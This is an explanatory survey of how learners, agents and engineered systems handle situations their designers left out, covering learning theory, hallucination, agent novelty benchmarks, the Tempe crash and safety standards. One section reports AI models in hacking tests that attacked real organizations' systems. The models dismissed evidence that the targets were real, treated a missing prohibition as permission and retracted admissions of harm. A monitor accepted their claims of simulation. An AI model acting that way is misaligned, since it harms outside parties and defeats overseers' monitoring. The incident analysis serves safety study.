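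The new result applies to learners that must answer with one of the candidates. Suppose a warehouse robot knows that the familiar objects are everything in aisle A plus everything on exactly one shelf elsewhere, and all its examples come from aisle A. Its answer must include one of those other shelves. If it always picks the same shelf for a given sample, that may be the one with the novel objects. If it picks at random from 100 shelves, it has only a 1% chance of accepting any particular wrong shelf. Ben-David and colleagues proved that such learning is possible exactly when the candidates have a finite VC dimension and every sample has a list of limited length, like the 100 shelves, to pick from.

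In a follow-up, *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC*, Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra (2026) study when a learner can succeed without making random choices. For one collection of candidates, the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that such a learner exists. This matters little for engineering, because a randomized learner succeeds on the same collection, and the paper gives an exact criterion for every countable set of inputs, which covers anything a digital computer can read.

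### Which assumptions can anyone check?

All these positive results assume some limit on where aliens can be, even those that seem to concern only familiar inputs. A smooth density of familiar inputs helps because the aliens lie where that density is zero. A list of candidate regions for the familiar inputs helps because the aliens lie outside the true region.

Familiar data can refute an assumption about familiar inputs but cannot fully confirm it. If an engineer assumes that all familiar readings lie between 0 and 1, a familiar reading of 1.3 proves this wrong, but a discrepancy of one millionth would go unnoticed. Familiar data alone also cannot show how far novel inputs are from familiar ones.

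Someone who controls the new inputs can make sure they differ from the known ones. A mint, for example, can make each new coin differ in weight from all its existing coins, and the maker of a sorting machine can rely on this. A forger, however, will try to match the weight of a real coin. Where nobody controls the new inputs, an engineer can use a field sample to measure the distance between the known kinds and aliens that have already appeared. For a kind that has not appeared yet, the engineer has to assume the distance or derive it from knowledge of how such kinds arise.

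### Does an open world make hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (Xu, 2025) applies similar reasoning to language models. Xu uses "open world" to mean that a system must deal with unlimited space, time and tasks, so its future need not resemble its past. This is different from the open-world assumption in logic.

A language model maps one text to another and learns this mapping from a finite set of examples. Many mappings fit the same examples but differ elsewhere. By the no-free-lunch theorem, none of them is better than the others unless we assume something about future inputs, and in an open world no such assumption is guaranteed to hold. Xu therefore separates errors that contradict the training data, which developers can correct in principle, from errors of generalization, which Xu considers inevitable. Bertrand Russell's turkey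 illustrates the second kind, because it is fed at the same time every day and still expects to be fed on the day it is slaughtered.

This is David Hume's point that past experience cannot guarantee a prediction, applied to language models. The point is correct, but Xu concludes more than it supports. A model whose experience cannot guarantee a right answer will not necessarily give a wrong one. The no-free-lunch theorem covers all possible worlds, including those where the past is no guide to the future, but Xu accepts that the real environment is at least partly stable, because no agent could adapt to a completely unstable one.

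Xu also considers two remedies, one of which is to let the model answer "I don't know". Xu objects that a system that knows 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to work out 1 × 2. This objection is reasonable, but it only shows that a useful system has to risk some errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models take more of this risk than they need to, because most tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty.

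The other remedy is a second model that detects the first one's errors. Xu replies that this only moves the problem to the detector, which also has to generalize. But a detector can still reduce the number of undetected errors. If a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and a detector catches 90% of those, only 0.5% of the answers are wrong and undetected, at least for the kinds of error the detector has been tested on.

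In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study such a detector, which receives one true statement after another and must eventually settle on whether a model ever produces false ones. They prove that this is exactly as hard as identifying the set of all true statements from examples, which is impossible for most collections of candidate sets. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains that the obstacle is over-generalization, because true examples will never contradict a learner's guess that includes too much.

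If the detector also receives false statements labeled as false, it can succeed for any countable collection of candidates. But this theorem assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with its label, so no statement stays novel forever.

### "Inevitable" and "rare"

A system can fail on infinitely many inputs and still have a very low error rate. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than 10,000 characters and no others. There are infinitely many such questions, but if only one in a million questions users ask is that long, the error rate is one in a million.

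*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some assignments of correct answers, every language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. It also proves that the probability of an error can be made as small as we like with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm. The second proof requires the training data to match the questions users will ask. The paper explicitly sets aside cases where the two differ, so it doesn't answer Xu's argument, which is about those cases.

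*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies how often a generator makes errors when it sees more and more strings from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of languages, no generator can limit itself to finitely many errors, but one can bring the error rate down to zero. For example, a generator that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on never stops making errors, but it has made only 1,000 after a million steps. Other collections have a minimum error rate, and the paper constructs such a collection for every rate above zero and up to 100%. These collections are uncountable and were built for the proofs, so they do not show what the minimum is for any real task.

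Xu's argument supports only the weaker meaning of "inevitable", that nobody can rule out errors in advance. It does not show that errors must be common, and Xu grants that they can often be made "rare or negligible" in sufficiently constrained domains.

### Detection in one particular world

The theorems about worlds without overlap show that every learning method fails in some world, but they do not show that there is a world in which every detector fails. In the sensor example, someone who knew where the gap was could write a perfect detector in one line. An engineer who builds a detector for one kind of stream or one factory does not need it to work in the others. Fang and colleagues similarly conclude that we should not expect one algorithm to work universally and that different settings need different algorithms.

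Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that the theory does not yet explain why detectors do as well as they do in practice. One possible reason is that the theorems concern a method's performance in the world where it does worst, whereas people don't choose benchmarks to make a method fail. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying average risk instead. They also suggest giving the detector a batch of unlabeled inputs at once, or letting it update during use, as some practical systems already do.

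The largest open question is whether aliens that resemble familiar inputs can be detected. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable, with suitable detectors, when aliens differ clearly from familiar inputs in both content and style, as photographs of textures differ from handwritten digits. They say it is still an open question whether detection is feasible when the content or style is similar, as in the insect survey.

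## What do AI agents do in situations their designers left out?

A classifier can reject an unfamiliar insect and leave a biologist to identify it. An agent, a program that acts repeatedly in pursuit of a goal, has to do something next, even if that is only to stop. To cope with a situation its designers left out, it has to detect that something is different, identify what, and change its plan in time. Researchers test these abilities by altering games and computer systems without telling the agent. Investigators have also reconstructed several failures outside the laboratory.

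### A lime-green Boardwalk

DARPA, a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a program called SAIL-ON that tested how AI agents handle situations their designers left out. A situation counted as novel if it violated an assumption, stated or unstated, in the agent's model of the world. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the tests that used Monopoly. One group built the agents and another secretly changed the game, so the builders couldn't prepare for a particular change. The agents had to adapt as they played, without stopping to retrain.

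The changes fell into three main types:

- An *attribute novelty* changes a property of something already in the game, such as the color or rent of a street.
- A *class novelty* adds a new kind of thing, such as a building that is neither a house nor a hotel.
- A *representation novelty* changes how the game is laid out or displayed. Examples are scrambling the Monopoly board and turning the screen upside down in Angry Birds.

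An agent can't reliably judge how much a change matters by how strange it looks. A Monopoly player must own every street of a color before building on any of them, and Boardwalk and Park Place are the only dark blue streets. If only Boardwalk turns lime green, its owner can build there without buying Park Place, but if both streets do, the agent can play on as before.

Adding a third die to Monopoly changes which properties are worth buying. Boardwalk is two spaces past Park Place, so with two dice a player can move from one to the other by rolling two ones, a 1/36 chance. With three dice the lowest roll is three, so that move is impossible. Neighboring streets of one color therefore bring in less rent from players who land on one after the other, while the railroads, which are spread around the board, keep their value.

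Each test was a series of games whose rules changed partway through, for example after the ninth of 40 games. The evaluators compared the agent's win rate before and after the change, and looked separately at the last games because an agent might need several games to adjust. An agent that won 60% of its games before the change, 30% just after it and 50% at the end would have recovered two-thirds of the drop. The agent also had to signal once it was confident that something had changed, which let the evaluators measure how quickly it noticed.

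Agents that couldn't adapt sometimes got stuck. In one demonstration using the board game Monopoly, every street except Boardwalk and Park Place turned green, which left only two possible monopolies. If two players each got one of the blue streets, neither would sell. All the players kept collecting $200 per lap, and the game could go on forever.

These experiments are fairer than ones in which a team invents its own surprises, but they are still easier than the real world. The evaluators had to program every change into the simulator, and they designed the software so that a change was unlikely to crash an agent. The agent therefore received information about each change in a format it could read. Each change also lasted for dozens of games, so an agent could lose several and still recover.

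### Repairing a model after a missed shot

*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) points out that planning research usually assumes designers know everything relevant about the environment before they deploy an agent. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, a design for planning agents that drops this assumption. A HYDRA agent detects that its environment has changed, works out how, and adapts its model. The model is written in PDDL+, a planning language that can describe both continuous motion and sudden events. The researchers built HYDRA agents for a version of Angry Birds, a pole-balancing problem and a task in Minecraft.

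In a simplified slingshot game, for example, the model might contain a launch speed of 20 meters per second and gravity of 10 meters per second squared.

1. The agent predicts the result of its plan. Over level ground, a bird launched at 45 degrees should travel 20²/10 = 40 meters, so the agent takes this shot at a target 40 meters away.
2. It compares the prediction with what happened. The bird lands at 50 meters, which is too large an error to put down to noise.
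3. It searches for a small change to the model that would explain the error. Lowering gravity to 9 gives a distance of 44 meters, and lowering it to 8 gives 50.
4. It plans again with the repaired model, which recommends a launch angle of about 27 degrees for the same target.

An agent cannot tell from the landing point alone which repair is right. A launch speed of 22.4 meters per second with the old gravity would also land the bird at 50 meters. But the bird would then be in the air for 3.2 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds under the weaker gravity, so an agent that compares the whole flight can tell the two repairs apart.

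Piotrowski and colleagues report that their method handled "a class of novelties" very quickly and in a way people can interpret. Interpretability is an advantage over retraining a neural network because an engineer can read a repair such as "gravity is now 8" and check it.

The words "a class of" matter because a search over changes to a model can find only changes that the model can express. Suppose the extra ten meters came from wind, which the model cannot represent. Lowering gravity to 8 would still fit the first shot. If the agent then shot in the opposite direction, the bird might land at 30 meters instead of the predicted 50, and no single value for gravity would fit both shots. The agent would have good evidence that its model was wrong but could not add the wind needed to correct it.

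A language model could supply a concept that an agent's designers left out. *Self-Evolving Software Agents* (2026) proposes an agent that updates its beliefs, chooses goals and carries out plans in a conventional reasoning loop. A separate module looks for needs that the agent's existing knowledge, goals and actions can't meet. When it finds one, it uses a language model to write new code, which can change how the agent perceives the world, what it aims for or what it can do. Such an agent could add a variable for wind instead of changing its estimate of gravity to account for the wind's effects.

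The module still needs a trigger, such as a missed shot, which the agent can measure. MYCIN's consultation about the cholera patient would not trigger it, because every step succeeded by the program's own standards.

### Strategies that stay the same

Many deployed systems can't repair themselves. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) tests how much this harms performance by changing the rules of games played by agents with fixed strategies. One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or defect. Normally, each gets 6 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

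Thirty strategies played each other under the normal payoffs and under 20 altered ones. Let A⁻(i, m) be strategy i's score against strategy m before a change, and A⁺(i, m) its score afterwards. The impact of the change on all n strategies is the average size of the difference:

Impact = Σ |A⁺(i, m) − A⁻(i, m)| / n(n − 1), summed over all pairs with i ≠ m

Multiplying every payoff by 100 had no effect. When the payoff for being betrayed was higher than the payoff for betraying, cooperative strategies did best. Across the 20 changes, the average scores of 27 of the 30 strategies shifted significantly at the 99% level. Always cooperating and always defecting had the most variable results, ranging from about 0.35 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is an even match. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, varied much less.

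That steadiness is weak evidence of an ability to cope with change. A player that copies its opponent ends up with nearly the same total as its opponent under any payoffs, so a score that compares the two will hardly move, even if both are doing badly. In a poker test of ten strategies under five rule changes, the player that acted at random had the highest average robustness. A new ranking of hands can't disrupt a player that ignores its cards. An agent can therefore be robust without being able to cope with a failed assumption, if it never relied on that assumption.

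### A directory that no longer accepts files

Language-model agents rely on many assumptions that nobody wrote down. An agent that types commands on a computer may save its results in a certain directory because such directories usually accept files. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) developed an automated way to find and break these assumptions.

The AGNI program starts with a task that an agent has already completed. A language model studies the successful attempts and lists the conditions they relied on. AGNI then changes one of those conditions, for example by making a directory read-only. It keeps the altered task only if the old solution fails, an adapted solution works, and a capable model succeeds at least once. The instructions stay the same, so the agent has to discover the change.

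The table gives the percentage of tasks that several models completed on two benchmarks.

| Model | Endless Terminals, original | Endless Terminals, altered | Terminal-Bench 2, original | Terminal-Bench 2, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 | 74.5 | 88.8 | 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 | 61.9 | 75.9 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 | 29.4 | 28.0 | 13.3 |
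| Average of all seven models | 84.1 | 53.4 | 56.2 | 39.8 |

Skill at the original tasks did not reliably predict how well a model adapted. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original Endless Terminals tasks but did much worse on the altered ones.

Singh and colleagues also ran a version in which the instructions revealed the change without saying how to deal with it. They measured how much of the lost performance this restored:

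recovery = (success when told − success when not told) / (original success − success when not told)

If an agent completes 80% of the original tasks, 50% of the altered ones, and 70% of the altered ones when told of the change, its recovery is two-thirds, because it regained 20 of the 30 percentage points it lost. In the experiment, telling the agents about the change restored a substantial part of the loss. Untold agents often saw evidence of the change but failed to work out what it meant. The weaker ones tended to repeat the approach that had failed and then give up.

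All these models can represent a read-only directory, so their difficulty was more like that of Dennett's robot R1, which had the fact about the bomb in memory but did not use it. The test could hardly include anything stranger, because GPT-5.5 designed the changes and had to overcome each one at least once, which excluded any change it could not think of or handle.

Singh and colleagues generated 4,000 pairs of original and altered tasks for training. Agents trained on the altered tasks did better on both new alterations and the original tasks. Having agents state the purpose of each step, such as inspecting, diagnosing or revising, also helped. Rewarding them directly for taking such steps changed their behavior but improved their results only slightly.

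### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

An agent on a public road may get only one chance to adapt. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The software was driving, and an Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how an automated driving system predicted where objects would go. The system classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", then combined the object's recent movements with a typical goal for that class. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along it. The system gave objects classified as "other" no goal and treated them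 as stationary.

The software didn't assign a goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. It could still predict that they would cross if it classified them as pedestrians long enough to measure their movement. But it discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's classification.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
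| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's way | Continues at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Continues |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Continues |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Continues |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Continues |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Continues |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Continues |
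| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Detects an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | | Supervisor takes the wheel at 39 mph |

The software tracked the woman throughout but never classified her as a pedestrian. It had a "none of these" category, as researchers on open-category classification recommend, but this didn't help because the software predicted that any object it couldn't identify would stay where it was. As in a closed-world database, missing information about movement counted as no movement.

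The late prediction left too little time to stop. The design limited braking to 7 meters per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, a car going 44 mph needs about 41 meters to stop, which it covers in 2.1 seconds without braking. The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent maneuvers. After that second, braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

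Uber knew that pedestrians jaywalk. Its training for supervisors used motorized dummies to simulate jaywalkers, and supervisors told investigators that they routinely encountered real ones. The test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. In Dietterich's terms, jaywalking was in the known universe but only partly in the modeled one.

The omission was also easy to repair. Uber added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians away from crosswalks, and had the software keep an object's history when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. But the simulation tested a hazard Uber had already added to the software, so it is little evidence of how the software would handle one its designers had still left out.

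The NTSB named the supervisor's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. For about five of the last six seconds before the crash, she was looking at the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also faulted Uber's procedures for assessing risk, which safety engineers do through hazard analysis.

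Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted, to prevent interference between the two companies' radars. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements and found that its system would have avoided a collision in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. A second system with a simpler job could therefore have made up for an omission in the first, even if nobody had identified the omission.

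### When every traffic light goes dark

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals across much of the city, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street and blocked traffic. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to proceed.

Remote help works well when one traffic signal fails. Suppose ten remote workers can each answer one request a minute. If five cars ask at the same time, each gets an answer within about a minute. If 50 cars ask, the last of them waits about five minutes at a junction where human drivers are also confused, and the cars held up behind it may also need help.

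Stopping to ask is a fallback, a simple action meant to be safe when a system can't handle a situation. Here its safety depended on how many other cars were stopping to ask at the same time, which a car couldn't determine from a single dark signal. An engineer could have tested one car at every dark junction in the city without finding the problem.

### A simulation connected to the internet

In the cases so far, either the software lacked a fact about the world or an agent failed to work out what had changed. In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models went wrong even though they had plenty of evidence and could interpret it.

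On July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which AI models broke into real organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computer and find a hidden piece of information. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

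Anthropic first said that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. To test whether the model could have recognized that it was acting on real systems, researchers showed separate copies of it the evidence from the run, one piece at a time. The copies classified 79% of the evidence as coming from real systems. During the run itself, the model clearly wrote this in only about 1% of its steps. At one point it noted that something looked like the real internet, but one step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

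The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a line explicitly saying that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package as planned. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of replays.

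Mythos 5, then, represented the possibility that the internet was real but dismissed it. A strong initial belief that it was in a simulation was reasonable, since it was in one according to its instructions and many of its training tasks had been simulated. But that belief should weaken as contrary evidence accumulates. Suppose the model starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation, then encounters three independent signs that are each ten times as likely on the real internet. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that the internet is real rises from 1% to 9%, then 50%, then 91%.

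The calculation fails if the alternative is a simulation good enough to imitate anything. Every sign of reality is as likely in such a simulation as in reality, so no sign can count against it. The catch-all hypothesis, "something else", has the same weakness. In another of the incidents, an internal research model tested its surroundings for a long time and concluded that it was in a simulation of this kind, a sealed copy of the entire internet.

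An agent that can't rule out being in a perfect simulation can still consider what would happen if the situation were real. Mythos 5 did this badly. When researchers interrupted it and it admitted some chance of real harm, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one and assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the website was reachable. Yet when asked, it said in 89% of its answers that the company was real. It raised the question of permission in only 1.5% of replays, but when researchers asked who had given permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

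The instructions did not list which systems were off limits, and Opus 4.7 treated the lack of a prohibition as permission. The school bus would make the same error if it crossed the railway line whenever it had no proof of a train. Adding evidence that the company was real barely changed the model's behavior. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

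Anthropic's testing had also left out exercises that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within their limits. The models also didn't always have a working way to quit. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but the command didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into somebody else's machine. When researchers replayed the internal model's run with a working way to give up, it gave up every time, within four turns of losing its target.

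A monitor can fail for the same reason as the agent it monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors, also a language model, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when Mythos 5's reasoning was hidden, but only about 1% when the reasoning was visible, because the monitor treated as true the repeated statements that everything was simulated.

Anthropic has since built tests that imitate these incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so it is hard to tell how they would behave on the real internet.

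## How do safety engineers deal with hazards nobody has listed?

Waymo's engineers had written a rule for a dark traffic signal, but the rule did not work well when signals went dark across a whole city. Engineers usually decide which situations need a rule by following a standard procedure, which Dietterich summarizes in four steps:

1. Define the task and the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions under which the system should work.
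2. List the known hazards. A hazard is a region of the system's possible states that is likely to lead to harm.
3. Put a margin of safety around each hazard.
4. Find the best control policy that respects all the margins.

For a driverless taxi, the domain might be city streets without snow. One hazard is being too close to a pedestrian, and the margin might be two meters. The taxi then drives as efficiently as it can without coming within two meters of any pedestrian.

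The argument that the taxi is safe has a hidden premise. Engineers can test whether it stays in its domain and avoids each listed hazard, but safety follows only if nothing else can cause harm:

harm → hazard₁ ∨ hazard₂ ∨ … ∨ hazardₙ

This is a closed-world assumption about hazards, and it resembles the "only if" half of Clark's completion. The operational design domain is meant to make the assumption more plausible by keeping the taxi away from conditions nobody has prepared for. That works for snow, which engineers know about and a car can detect. But engineers can exclude only the conditions they think of, and a domain whose description doesn't mention citywide power cuts includes them by default.

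### Firebreaks in the wrong place

The fourth step can make a design more vulnerable to hazards missing from the list. As Dietterich pointed out in 2017, the best solution to an optimization problem often lies on the boundary of the constraints, where the model is most likely to be wrong. An optimized taxi will pass people at exactly two meters if that saves time, which leaves no extra margin if there is an unlisted reason to stay further away.

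Jean Carlson and John Doyle developed a general theory of this effect, called *highly optimized tolerance*. On their account, engineered systems are "robust yet fragile" because optimization protects them against the disturbances their designers expected and leaves them exposed to others. A simplified version of one of their models, a forest with firebreaks, shows the tradeoff. Suppose a strip of forest covers 100 hectares, lightning has only ever struck the westernmost 20, and the forester can build only four firebreaks. If the forester puts one every five hectares in the west, no fire there burns more than five hectares. If the forester instead spaces them evenly along the whole strip, each fire burns 20 hectares. The first layout cuts the area burned to a quarter as long as lightning strikes only in the west, but a single strike in the east then burns 80 hectares instead of 20.

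The even layout gives some protection against strikes nobody predicted, but it does worse in every ordinary fire, so it is hard to defend to anyone who asks which hazard the money is for. Dietterich suggests that AI researchers look to biology, where redundancy is common. Most human genes come in two copies, and many organisms have several ways to produce a critical molecule. The Volvo braking system that Uber switched off before the Tempe crash was this kind of redundancy.

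### Four kinds of scenario

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, explicitly covers hazards that nobody has listed yet. It addresses the "safety of the intended functionality", which ISO (2022) defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, such as gaps in the specification. The standard therefore applies even when nothing is broken, as with the Tempe car, whose software predicted the pedestrian's path just as its designers had specified.

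The standard divides the scenarios in a vehicle's operational design domain into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. When somebody discovers a hazardous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2. When engineers change the design so that the scenario no longer causes harm, it moves to area 1. Much of the work is finding *triggering conditions*. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* describes these as specific conditions in a driving scenario that make the system react and may lead to a hazardous event. A low sun behind a traffic light could be one, if the glare hides a red signal from the camera.

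According to ASAM, the standard requires evidence that the vehicle behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. It does not require area 3 to be empty, because nobody could confirm that it was. The standard's published contents list includes a section on evaluating the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios and another on what to observe once vehicles are in use, which ISO calls "operation phase activities".

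The number of hazardous scenarios engineers have found is a poor measure of how many remain. Finding 50 in a month could mean that area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, is nearly exhausted or that it is enormous. A falling rate of discovery is better evidence, for the same reason that Good–Turing estimation works, but only if the engineers keep searching with the same methods and effort.

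Many unknown scenarios are unlisted combinations of familiar conditions. Ten conditions, such as lighting, rain and road surface, with five settings each, give almost ten million combinations. A simulator can try far more of these than a test driver can. But it cannot vary a condition for which it has no setting, so it will miss scenarios that depend on that condition, however many combinations it tries.

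### A reward for confident errors

Ordinary testing is an inefficient way to find errors that a model makes with high confidence. Suppose a classifier screens web pages for hate speech, and one in 1,000 of the pages it confidently passes should have been blocked. A reviewer who checks those pages at random will read about 1,000 for each error found. Checking only the pages on which the classifier is unsure is quicker, but it misses these errors because the classifier is confident about them.

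Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2015), turned the search into a paid game. People submitted examples that they expected a model to get wrong, and larger errors earned larger rewards. A hateful page that the classifier rated 2% likely to be hateful would earn more than one it rated 45% likely. Players found more errors than traditional methods did, and many more in which the model was confident of its wrong answer. The errors often formed coherent groups that the model had missed altogether, so engineers can repair a whole group at once.

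In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues automated much of the search. One of their examples is a classifier that learned from pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats, and therefore labels white dogs as cats with high confidence. Their method sorts the model's confident predictions into groups with similar features. It then repeatedly picks a group and has a person label one member. It picks groups that have produced errors more often, but still checks the others occasionally in case they contain errors too.

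The gain depends on how well the groups isolate the errors. Suppose a classifier confidently labels 1,000 pictures "cat", but 50 show white dogs. Checking 100 pictures at random finds about five errors. If the program finds a group of 100 that contains 40 of the dogs, checking that group finds all 40. If the features do not separate the dogs from the cats, the errors are spread across all the groups and the program does no better than random checking.

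Both papers use "unknown unknown" to mean a confident error, which is not quite the same as an aspect of the world that a model cannot represent. A white dog, for example, still belongs to one of the classifier's two categories. The human game can also uncover things the model cannot represent, because players may have knowledge that the model lacks. If doctors had been paid to find cases in which MYCIN's advice would harm a patient, they could have submitted the cholera case.

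### The pedestrian who jumped clear

Engineers can also learn from events that almost caused harm, which are usually far more common than accidents. In the simple case, a system enters the safety margin around a known hazard. If a taxi should stay two meters from pedestrians but passes one meter from someone, its records show the violation.

In a near miss Dietterich describes, a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car's software finds that the car kept the required two meters away and registers no problem, but the car kept that distance only because the pedestrian moved. To recognize the near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if she had kept walking.

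That calculation needs a model of how pedestrians move, and that model may be wrong. The Tempe software predicted that objects it could not identify would stay still. If it had used the same prediction to look for near misses, an unidentified person stepping out of the car's path would have seemed to be in no danger from the start. A separate model or a person watching the video might catch the error. Companies' own videos tend to show the car reacting to people instead. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) describes a clip in which a pedestrian runs out from behind a parked car and the taxi stops in time. Such a clip is good evidence about the car's reactions, but it doesn't show how often people have to react to the car.

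Dietterich also draws on research into organizations that run dangerous technology with few accidents. Their staff assume that the system has failure modes nobody has seen yet, and treat anomalies and near misses as symptoms of a problem. In a crisis, whoever can solve the problem takes charge, regardless of rank. Dietterich notes that only humans currently detect and compensate for disturbances such as new regulations or staff cuts, which tend to push a system toward the edge of what is safe.

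UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe. It asks developers to check this argument against what happens in operation, using *safety performance indicators*, measurements that can show a claim in the safety case to be false. Suppose a developer claims that pedestrians have to dodge its cars less than once per million miles, but the fleet's records show three such events per million. The claim is false even if nobody was hurt, and the developer has to find out why. The unexpected result is evidence of a problem with the safety case as well as the car. But indicators cover only what somebody chose to measure, so engineers also need a way to investigate events that no indicator covers.

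A newly discovered kind of hazard may require new sensors and state variables, which is closer to redesigning the system than to retraining it. Dietterich therefore recommends keeping the design process "on standby" after a product's release, so engineers can return to it when something unexpected happens.

### Three billion hours without a failure

One kind of evidence does not depend on a list of hazards at all. Engineers can run a system under realistic conditions and count its failures, whatever their cause. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is:

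P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

When the failure rate λ is 3/T, the chance of getting through a T-hour test without a failure is e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is lower for any higher rate. After T hours without a failure, engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. For example, a thousand hours without a failure supports a claim of less than one failure in about 333 hours.

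Some equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 342,000 years for one copy of the system. Even 10,000 copies running day and night would need about 34 years.

In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method gets around this problem. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one in ten billion per hour. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure. They then examined two shortcuts.

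One shortcut is to remove bugs and extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, the chance that a program failed on a given input fell from 98% with one bug removed to less than 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would make the program reliable enough. But each bug is harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing.

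The other shortcut is to have several teams write the same program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Programmers find the same inputs difficult. They may also work from the same specification, so anything it leaves out can be missing from every version. Butler and Finelli add that showing independence for very reliable programs would itself take centuries of testing.

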